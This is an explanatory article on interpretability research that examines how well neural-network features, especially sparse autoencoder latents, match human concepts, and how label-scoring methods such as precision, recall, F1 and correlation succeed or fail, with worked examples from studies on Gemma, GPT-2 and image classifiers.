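# When a model's features do not match human concepts: granularity, ambiguity and fragility

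## Features, concepts and what a match between them would be

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. In much of this work, a researcher finds a number inside the network that rises on certain inputs, looks at those inputs, and gives the number a name such as "French text" or "dog snout". The number is a feature, the name is its label, and the property of being French text is a concept. Later users rely on the label when they read the feature to detect French or change it to alter what the network does. But the label often fits badly. The feature may rise on only some French text, or on both French text and recipes, or it may stop responding when somebody rewords a sentence.

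### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes such a list for every token at every layer. In Pythia-70M, a small model that researchers often use for experiments, the list has 512 entries. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and most researchers in the field think of activations this way.

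A neuron is one coordinate of the activation space. A direction is a fixed set of weights over all the coordinates, and its value is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which favors features that line up with individual neurons. The residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a language model adds its output, has no such operation, so there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with any one of its coordinates.

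A linear probe finds a direction for a concept chosen beforehand. The researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights are the direction. If the classifier succeeds, a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about the concept, but the network doesn't necessarily use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses this limit.

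Single neurons were the obvious first unit of analysis, and some neurons in image classifiers do respond cleanly to a curve or a dog snout. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered the explanation that turned the field away from neurons. It showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case every neuron responds to several features. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features stored along such directions interfere with each other, since each active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but the interference is small when features are rarely active together.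 In one experiment, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it kept two and dropped three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller example to show why the trick works. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, can store two yes-or-no features. A positive h means that the first is present, and a negative h means that the second is. If each occurs independently with probability p, this reading fails only when both occur at once, which has probability p² and is therefore very unlikely for rare features. The survey also warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons. If two features lie along the axes of two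 neurons and we rotate them by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular. Barez and colleagues also still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The dispute matters less for the choice of unit, because with or without superposition, the features lie along directions that don't match any single neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

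A probe needs a concept to start from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only activations. It is a small network, separate from the model under study, that learns to rebuild the model's activation vector x from a few active units out of many. Researchers call these units latents and the whole set a dictionary, whose width m is the number of latents, usually well above the length of x. In the standard form, the SAE computes

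a = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D a + c

and training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first line is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so latent i is active only if the dot product of its row of E with x, shifted by its bias, is positive. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of D, each scaled by the activity of its latent. So each latent has two vectors, a row of E that determines when it fires and a column of D that determines what it contributes to the output. The label normally comes from the inputs on which the latent fires, so it reflects the encoder.

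In the training sum, ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error and the rest is the sparsity penalty. Ideally the penalty would apply to the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The usual SAE penalises the total activity instead. Designers also fix the length of the decoder's columns; otherwise training could shrink every activity and lengthen every column to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the SAE any sparser. The Top-K variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input.

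This objective doesn't refer to human concepts. Training keeps a latent because it helps to rebuild activations with few active latents. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) also point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many different dictionaries rebuild the same activations about equally well, so a low error cannot identify the one whose latents mean something.

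Researchers label features after finding them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages on which a latent fired and write a description. For one of the first few latents in their dictionary, GPT-4 wrote that it responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. That description may well be accurate, but it is hard to call this combination a concept.

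### Concepts and responses as sets

*Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. We can make this correspondence measurable by treating the feature and the concept as sets drawn from a fixed collection of inputs, which may be tokens in their contexts, images, or regions of images. Let C be the set of inputs that have the concept and F the set of inputs on which the feature fires.

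Which tokens belong to F depends on how strongly the feature must activate to count as firing. The natural threshold for an SAE latent is zero, but a higher one can give a different F. Cunningham and colleagues plotted the activity of a latent that they interpreted as an apostrophe detector. Its strong activations fell almost entirely on apostrophes, while some of its weak ones fell on other punctuation. With a high threshold, F therefore lies almost entirely within the set of apostrophes, and with a threshold of zero it also includes some other punctuation.

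Two ratios describe how F and C compare. Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present, |F ∩ C| / |F|. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires, |F ∩ C| / |C|. Suppose that a text contains 1,000 tokens of legal language and that a feature labelled "legal language" fires on 500 tokens, 450 of them legal. Its precision is 0.9 and its recall 0.45. Someone who looked only at the firings would think the label excellent. For a concept that occurs and a feature that fires at least once, five relations are possible:

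| Relation of F to C | Precision | Recall | Example: a feature labelled "dog" that fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | every dog and nothing else |
| Narrower | 1 | below 1 | poodles |
| Broader | below 1 | 1 | all mammals |
| Partial overlap | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | animals on grass |
| Disjoint | 0 | 0 | cars |

If we ignore its weak activations, the apostrophe latent belongs in the second row. Other latents in the same dictionary fired on other apostrophes, one in contractions such as "we'll" and another in "don't".

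Both ratios also depend on which inputs are used. A "dog" feature that also fires on wolves has perfect precision in a set of household photographs, because the set contains no wolves.

### What a full match demands

One feature matches one label if its precision and recall are both 1. But a dictionary has thousands of latents and a language has thousands of words, so a full match has to hold in both directions, with one concept for each feature and one feature for each concept. Suppose a latent fires on every cat and every car. Someone looking for a latent that covers the concept "cat" will find this one, with perfect recall, but someone looking for the concept behind the latent will get both cats and cars. The apostrophe latents have the reverse problem. We can describe reasonably well what each one responds to, but it takes several of them to cover all the apostrophes.

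A match also requires stability. Barez and colleagues include this in their definition of a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts. The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, depending on the sentence, but the concept "financial institution" is the same in a novel as in a tax form. A feature labelled "financial institution" should therefore respond similarly to two inputs that differ only in ways that don't affect the concept, such as a paraphrase or a corrected typing error.

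If F and C matched on all possible inputs, stability would add nothing, because any rewording that kept an input in C would also keep it in F. In practice, the match is only measured on a sample. Ordinary text contains few pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the concept, so a feature can agree with its label over the whole sample and still turn off when someone rewords a sentence. A feature's value can also fall from strong to faint without reaching zero, and comparing the two sets would not detect this.

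### A brief history, 2017 to 2023

The three methods below are older work. They matter here for what each took for granted about human concepts.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) started from a list of concepts. They merged several image collections in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly down to the pixel, and gave each concept a label that corresponded to an English word. For every unit of an image classifier, they took the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and compared them with the marked regions for every concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the shared area exceeded 4 percent of the combined area, a low bar, and it kept only its best label if several passed. This method assumes that the concepts worth finding are already on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit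 that responds cleanly to something outside the collection scores badly. Naming was loose even for concepts on the list. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk", for example, while a human annotator had called it "horizontal lines". Their best-known experiment rotated the 256 coordinates of one layer at random. The rotated layer carried the same information, but 80 percent fewer distinct concepts matched a unit, so in that network the neurons were better units of analysis than arbitrary directions.

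In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define a concept with a set of examples, sometimes as few as 30 images from a search engine. A linear classifier separates the network's activations for these examples from those for random images, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary, called a concept activation vector, represents the concept. The method assumes that a linear map connects human concepts to activations. It also yields a vector for any set of images, even a random one, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded vectors whose effect on the network's output was inconsistent. A vector may also reflect the chosen examples more than the concept. When they used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest.

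Early dictionary learning on language models did not use human concepts to find features. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" directions belonging to the network, and that an SAE can recover them. People, or GPT-4, described the features only after the SAE had found them. Researchers hoped the resulting latents would be nameable, and on average they were easier to describe than neurons. Later work uses human concepts as a check. Rocchi and colleagues test whether a few SAE directions, added with non-negative weights, can rebuild directions that a vision model learned from human labels. They call those labels a partial reference, not ground truth, because the annotators' choices and biases shaped them.

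### Matching as the alignment of sets

Researchers doing this work had not agreed on definitions of its central terms. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature". The first, any function of the input, was too loose because it would count arbitrary mixtures of cat and car as features. The second, a property that humans understand, was too strict because a protein-folding model might rely on chemical structure that nobody has described yet. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular and advised against settling on one too early.

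Four years later, little had changed. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, published in June, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote of SAEs that "a principled definition of 'concept' and 'learning' remains unclear". They trace the problem to an old division in philosophy between the Platonic view that a concept exists apart from its instances and the class-nominalist view that it is the set of its instances. They adopt the second view because researchers already label latents by looking at examples. Under this definition, two ideas that cover the same inputs are one concept. If every pinstripe in a collection is on an executive and every executive wears pinstripes, comparing sets cannot separate the pattern from the job.

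In this framework, learning a concept means aligning the set of inputs on which latents fire with the set of the concept's instances, and there are three degrees of success. A latent, or a group of latents firing together, *detects* a concept if it fires on every instance, apart from cases of zero probability. Detection requires only full recall, so a latent that fires on everything achieves it. A latent or group *separates* the concept if it also fires on no other input in the data. It *approximates* the concept if the two sets agree, up to a stated error, over the whole activation space, including regions that the data never reached.

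Some mismatches come from insisting on one latent per concept. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if such a boundary puts all of the concept on one side and everything else on the other. No such boundary exists for a concept that others surround. Zhang and colleagues built a case like this in two dimensions. The best single latent reached an F1 score of 0.405 (a score of 1 means perfect precision and recall), and seven latents required to fire together reached 0.887.

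They also tested the framework on 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The concepts were the first letters of tokens, so it was clear which tokens belonged to each. For each letter, they considered the latents that fired on at least 70 percent of its tokens and chose the one that fired least often overall. Only 5 percent of the chosen latents roughly matched their letter. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the closest description they could give was that such latents track a letter near the start of the token. The 70 percent rule guarantees fair recall, so it tends to select latents that are too broad. A rule that started from precision would have selected more narrow ones. But the choice of rule less easily explains why, across a larger family of such spelling concepts, going from a concept to its latent and back returned the original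 concept in only 0.3 percent of cases.

F is a set of inputs, like C, so the framework counts it as a concept too, whether or not any language has a word for it. Whether a feature is "polysemantic" then depends on both the feature and the vocabulary used to describe it. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's argument that a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects a single shape shared by cats and cars. The neuron responds to both, and has long been a standard example of a neuron with two meanings.

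## How agreement with a label is scored, and what each score misses

A label amounts to a prediction about which inputs a feature fires on, so we can score it by comparing that prediction with the feature's activations. Some researchers ask crowdworkers whether a label fits the images on which a neuron fires most strongly. Others measure how much a neuron's active regions overlap with regions that annotators have marked, or have a language model guess the activations token by token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that the evaluations in 19 studies share one form despite such differences, and tested which scores fall when the label gets worse.

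### Two vectors and a score

For n inputs, let aᵢ be the feature's activation on input i, and let cᵢ record whether that input has the concept in the label. The entry cᵢ may be 0, 1 or a number in between, such as the share of raters who think the concept is present. A score is a function of the vectors a and c. Oikarinen and colleagues call this framework NeuronEval. Within it, evaluations can differ in the function, the source of c, the choice of inputs, and whether one entry stands for a whole input or for a single pixel or token. The inputs used for scoring should not be the ones used to write the label, since a label can fit its own examples by accident.

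Some scores need a yes-or-no answer to whether the feature fires. Let fᵢ be 1 if aᵢ exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and round c to 0 or 1 as well. The sum Σ fᵢcᵢ then counts the firings on which the concept is present. In this notation, precision and recall, and two scores that combine them, are

precision = Σ fᵢcᵢ / Σ fᵢ

recall = Σ fᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

IoU = Σ fᵢcᵢ / (Σ fᵢ + Σ cᵢ − Σ fᵢcᵢ)

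F1 = 2 Σ fᵢcᵢ / (Σ fᵢ + Σ cᵢ)

IoU, or intersection over union, is the ratio that had to exceed 4 percent in Network Dissection. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank a set of labels in the same order. Correlation needs no threshold:

r = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here ā and c̄ are the means of the two vectors, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. If both vectors contain only zeros and ones, and the ones are rare, r is close to the square root of precision times recall, so, like F1, it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

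Papers differ in which ratio they call precision. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the firings, so their "precision" and "recall" are swapped relative to the formulas above.

### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three, so the right label is "pet". They compared this label with three wrong ones using precision, recall and IoU. F1 and correlation can be calculated from the same vectors.

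| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

Precision is perfect for "animal" as well as for "pet", and recall is perfect for "dog" and "cat" as well. The other three scores single out "pet". (Correlation has no value for "animal" because that label applies to all six pictures and so doesn't vary.)

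Many studies measure only one of the two ratios. The most common human evaluation measures precision at a high threshold, by showing people the inputs on which a feature fires most strongly and asking whether the label fits them. Someone who sees the two dogs and the cat next to the label "animal" will agree all three times, without finding out that the neuron does not fire on bears. A feature that is narrower than its label can therefore get a perfect score. Studies use this method largely because it takes little effort, as raters only have to judge the few inputs on which the feature fires. The top inputs may also be unrepresentative. Researchers found this with the language model BERT, where different datasets suggested different labels for the same neuron.

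Other studies start from the label and generate inputs to match it. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes one such system, MAIA. To evaluate its labels, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should make the unit fire and seven for unrelated images. An image generator produces the pictures, and the researchers compare the unit's average activations on the two groups. If the label is "dog", the pet neuron fires on all the generated dogs and not on the unrelated pictures. Neither group includes cats, so the test essentially measures recall and doesn't reveal that the neuron is broader than its label.

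Adding ordinary pictures as negative examples helps only partly, because some will contain dogs that nobody has marked, which leaves gaps in c. Researchers who generate inputs therefore tend to choose scores that these gaps hardly affect. But a label that is too narrow misses real examples in the same way, so those scores hardly penalize it either. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with human raters and recall with generated inputs, then combining the two into F1.

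### Halving and doubling the labels

To test scores on real units, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with a known correct label and damaged the label in two ways. In the missing labels test, they deleted each positive entry of c with probability one half, as if "pet" had shrunk to "dog". In the extra labels test, they turned random negative entries of c positive until it had about twice as many positives as before, as if "pet" had grown to "animal". A usable score should fall in both tests. They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and recorded the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001.

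Oikarinen and colleagues did this in eight settings. Four used image classifiers, two of them with output neurons and two with hidden neurons. Two used detectors for attributes of birds such as wing colour. One of these used neurons that had become dedicated to the attributes during training, and the other used linear probes. The last two settings used the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for 500 common tokens. Output neurons have known functions because training forces each one to predict a particular class or token. The functions of hidden neurons aren't known in advance, so the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which gives IoU an advantage in those two settings. They also simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, for concepts present in anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90 percent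 of cases in both tests, on average over the real settings and over the simulations.

Five of the 18 scores passed. The table gives the share of real units for which ten of them fell.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
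| Correlation, half the sample from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |

Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is drawn by varying the cut-off at which cᵢ counts as "present". Deleting labels at random leaves recall unchanged on average, so recall rises about as often as it falls. This is why it fell for 45.7 percent of units in the first test.

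F1 and IoU passed less reliably than their averages suggest. When half the labels were removed, both scores fell for only 57 percent of the 365 output neurons of a scene classifier, while correlation, which uses no threshold, fell for 99 percent. The threshold used for F1 and IoU may explain the difference. If it is so high that the feature counts as firing on far fewer inputs than have the label, deleting half the labels halves the numerator of F1 and nearly halves its denominator, so F1 barely changes.

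Real categories are not random subsets of each other, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one image classifier with parent and child concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same five scores passed, and some of the others improved. AUC, for instance, fell for 52 percent of neurons when a real parent concept replaced the label, compared with 17 percent when random extra labels were added.

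### Rare concepts and top-heavy samples

Most of the failures occur because some scores stop working when concepts are rare. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of a million tokens, and its label applies to those 100 and to 100 others. Recall is then 0.5, F1 is 0.67 and correlation is 0.71. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and feature agree, is 0.9999, because both are absent from almost all tokens. AUC is the chance that a random token on which the feature fires has a higher cᵢ than a random token on which it doesn't, with ties counting half. It is 0.99995, because the label applies to only 100 of the 999,900 tokens on which the feature doesn't fire. So a label twice as broad as it should be gets nearly perfect accuracy and AUC. More of the scores passed with the bird attributes, each of which occurs in at least 5 percent of the pictures. The choice of score matters a lot for SAE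 latents, because they are designed to fire rarely.

Rare features also require large random samples. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, a random sample of a few hundred will probably contain no firings. Many studies therefore take half of their sample from the inputs on which the feature fires most strongly and the other half at random. Correlation passes both tests on the full data but fails with this kind of sample. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Doubling the labels adds no wrong labels to the top inputs, since the correct label already covers them, so it can affect the score only if at least one of the 25 random inputs gets an extra label. When the concept is present in one input in 100, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 percent, and in the simulation the score fell in 22.6 percent of cases. When the concept is present in one input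 in 1,000, the score fell in 2.7 percent of cases.

So the top-heavy sample makes correlation behave almost like precision. Weighting the oversampled inputs less, in proportion to how much more likely they were to be sampled, corrects for this. Oikarinen and colleagues note that with such a correction, correlation can pass the extra labels test.

### Finding the right label among wrong ones

A score that falls when the label gets worse can still be bad at picking the right label from a long list. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in ten settings, again using units of known function, such as output neurons and probes. They scored every unit against every label and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. The result is 1 if all correct pairs rank first and close to 0 for random guessing.

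Correlation scored highest, averaging 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU, both at 0.81. Precision, which the paper calls "recall", scored 0.67, and correlation with top-heavy samples scored 0.66. Recall scored 0.80, nearly as high as F1, even though it fails the missing labels test.

Precision does worse when some labels contain others. It scored 0.999 on an image classifier with 1,000 separate classes. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, with a unit for each, precision's score dropped to 0.08, while correlation still scored 0.94. A neuron that responds to one breed of dog has perfect precision for the breed, and also for "dog" and "animal". Judging the strongest firings works well if a list of labels has no parent and child concepts, but people label language-model features with ordinary vocabulary, which is full of such concepts.

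### Labels written and scored by language models

A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to label. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 excerpts on which the neuron fired strongly, along with the activation on each token, and asked for a short description. To score the description, they used GPT-4 as a simulator that read the description and a text, then predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the vector of true activations, a, and the vector of the simulator's predictions, c.

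GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in this way. OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. These scores come from samples that mixed top and random excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for this choice: neurons fire rarely, and a polysemantic neuron may have no short description that covers everything it does, though its strongest firings may still have one. OpenAI accordingly says in the summary that a score of 0.8 means the description accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour.

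Based on the extra labels test, we would expect many of these high-scoring descriptions to be too broad, and other researchers found that they were. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6 percent of neurons that counted as best explained. These neurons fired on only 64 percent of the inputs that fitted their descriptions. This percentage is the recall, though the paper calls it precision.

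Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model was running and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved, compared with the effect of replacing the activations with their average:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the mean activation)

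A score of 1 means that the simulated activations work perfectly in place of the neuron's real ones, and 0 means that they work no better than a constant. This test took too much compute to run on every neuron, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which agreed with it reasonably well.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted automated labelling to SAEs. A latent in their dictionaries is active in less than 0.01 percent of contexts, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. They therefore replaced the simulator's numerical guesses with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, a language model uses the label to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. With Llama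 3.1 70B as the judge, detection cost an estimated $588 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing $676. Simulation cost between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on whether the model could predict all tokens in one pass.

EleutherAI, the research group behind this method, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues note that a label that identifies the right tokens but not their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. But detection shows that the first label is too broad only if the passages where the latent doesn't fire include other uses of "stop".

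The test passages often won't reveal that a label is too broad. When Paulo and colleagues compared labelling methods, they tested each label on 100 passages on which the latent fired and 100 on which it didn't. Oikarinen and colleagues call accuracy on two groups of equal size balanced accuracy, and it failed the extra labels test. If one random passage in 100 contains the word "stop", the 100 silent passages will contain it about once, and a label that wrongly predicts firing on every "stop" will lose about half a percentage point. Paulo and colleagues say that the selection of silent passages could be improved. Passages that resemble the ones on which the latent fires would make a much harder test.

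They did better with the passages on which the latent fires, drawing equally from each tenth of its activation range. This revealed a difference that a score based on the top examples would have hidden. Given only the strongest firings, the labelling model wrote short, specific labels that fitted those firings well but the weaker ones much less well. Given a mixture, it wrote labels that covered more of the range but were sometimes too vague to mean much.

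Paulo and colleagues also compared their scores with human judgment. People rated how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a full description of the activations. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that take less compute did much worse. One measures how much a label helps a language model predict the passage (0.34), and the other compares numerical summaries of the label and the passage (0.32). This ranking is limited evidence of which score is best, because the ratings mainly measure precision. They reflect how well a label suits a passage, and do not account for passages that fit the label but do not activate the latent.

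### Scores, truth and use

A good score must pass the two sanity tests, but passing them isn't enough, as cosine similarity shows. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons. This doesn't change what the neurons respond to, and the next layer could easily compensate for it. But cosine similarity then matched the neurons with very general labels and lost almost all its ability to find the right ones. The other scores didn't change at all, which is a good reason to prefer correlation.

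None of the settings included SAE latents, either. The results for rare concepts should carry over to them, since those results follow from the formulas and not from any particular network. The ranking of the scores is less certain to carry over, because output neurons are each trained to represent a single class and may differ systematically from features that were not trained to match a chosen concept.

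All of these scores also depend on c being correct. If raters overlook a concept, the feature's correct firings on it count as errors. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) planned a crowdsourced study with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at a cost of about $2.20 for each neuron and label, and expected errors of 20 to 25 percent in the resulting correlations. With automated labelling, another language model makes the errors. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that use a simulator's correlation, and warns that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the description.

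Even with a perfect c, a latent can agree with a label that doesn't match a human concept. The framework accepts any description as a label, so the latent that fires on every cat and every car gets an F1 of 1 with the label "cat or car". A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

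A low score can also mislead, because NeuronEval only covers labels that describe a feature's inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-9B whose inputs had no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. When they activated it artificially, the model produced words to do with reputation. They scored such effects by measuring how much more easily a language model could predict the label after reading the altered output. Among the latents they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure.

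## Features finer than the label

The only problem with a feature that has high precision and low recall may be that its label is too broad. If a latent labelled "dog" fires on every poodle and nothing else, relabelling it "poodle" raises its recall to 1. Researchers call it feature splitting when a dictionary has separate latents for poodles, terriers and other breeds, while a smaller or less sparse dictionary has one latent for dogs.

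An unreliable feature can produce the same two numbers. A latent that fires on a random half of all dogs also has perfect precision and low recall. In a split, however, a narrower description predicts which dogs the latent fires on, and other latents fire on the rest. No description picks out a random half. (A latent can also follow the broad concept and skip a few cases that more specific latents take over. This is called absorption, and a later section covers it.)

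### One letter, two latents

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the concept "starts with L" split cleanly into a lowercase and an uppercase latent in Gemma-2-2B. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used the first letters of tokens as concepts. Their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on this model. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and looked for latents whose encoder rows pointed in a similar direction to the probe. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, two matched the probe for L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with an uppercase "L", such as "LIFT" or "Louise".

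Suppose that a text contains 1,000 tokens starting with L, 850 of them lowercase, and that one latent fires on exactly the lowercase ones and another on exactly the uppercase ones. Together they detect every L. Tested alone as a detector of the letter, the lowercase latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92, while the uppercase latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.15 and an F1 of 0.26.

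Chanin and colleagues use this gain from combining latents to detect splits automatically, with a method called k-sparse probing. They first train a probe for the letter on the activities of all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They keep the k latents with the largest weights, train an ordinary probe on those alone, and measure its F1 on held-out tokens. They then repeat this with k + 1 latents and count a split if F1 rises by more than 0.03. For L, F1 jumps between k = 1 and k = 2, while for N it stays roughly level. They chose the threshold after looking at cases like these, in which a split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

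Some splits will escape this test. If one latent covers a share s of the concept and a second covers the rest, both with perfect precision, adding the second raises F1 by

1 − 2s / (1 + s) = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

This exceeds 0.03 only if s is below about 0.94, so the test does not count a sibling that covers less than about 6 percent of the concept. The test can also miss very fine splits. If 100 latents shared a concept equally, adding the second would raise F1 only from about 0.02 to 0.04, and the test would detect no split.

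The test can also count a split where there is none. A probe can give a latent a negative weight, so the second latent may help by cancelling the first one's false positives. Chanin and colleagues therefore say only that a jump makes a split likely. For L, they confirmed the split by looking at the tokens on which the two latents fired.

### Sparsity and coloured shapes

Chanin and colleagues found that splits became more frequent as dictionaries became sparser, across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They measured sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. But splitting doesn't require extreme sparsity. The dictionary with the two L latents has an L0 of 105, above the range of about 25 to 50 where first-letter latents were most accurate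 in the first half of the model.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured shapes to explain the effect of sparsity. In the example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

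We can calculate how much the larger dictionary reduces the penalty on total activity. Let u be the direction for "blue" and v the direction for "square", perpendicular and of length 1, so that a blue square produces the activation vector u + v. With separate latents, each has an activity of 1 and the total is 2. A single latent with the decoder column (u + v)/√2, also of length 1, reconstructs the same vector with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the combined latents lower the training loss on every input as long as the dictionary has room for them. This reduction grows with the weight λ on the penalty, and therefore with the sparsity the designer asks for.

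A "blue square" latent covers only part of "blue", but it also combines "blue" with "square". The same may be true of the two L latents. If Gemma stores a token's letter and case along separate directions, then "lowercase l" is a combination that the SAE formed to keep fewer latents active. If Gemma stores "l" and "L" as unrelated features, then the SAE's latents match the model's own features. The latents would fire on the same tokens in both cases.

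### Two clusters and a thousand latents

Unlike the coloured shapes, the split that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* did not follow lines that people could name. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. The activations in the parts of the model that do this task reflect which name came first, a property with only two values. In one attention head, SAEs trained on such sentences regularly divided this property among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences, the sets hardly overlapped, and nobody could say what the sentences in a set had in common.

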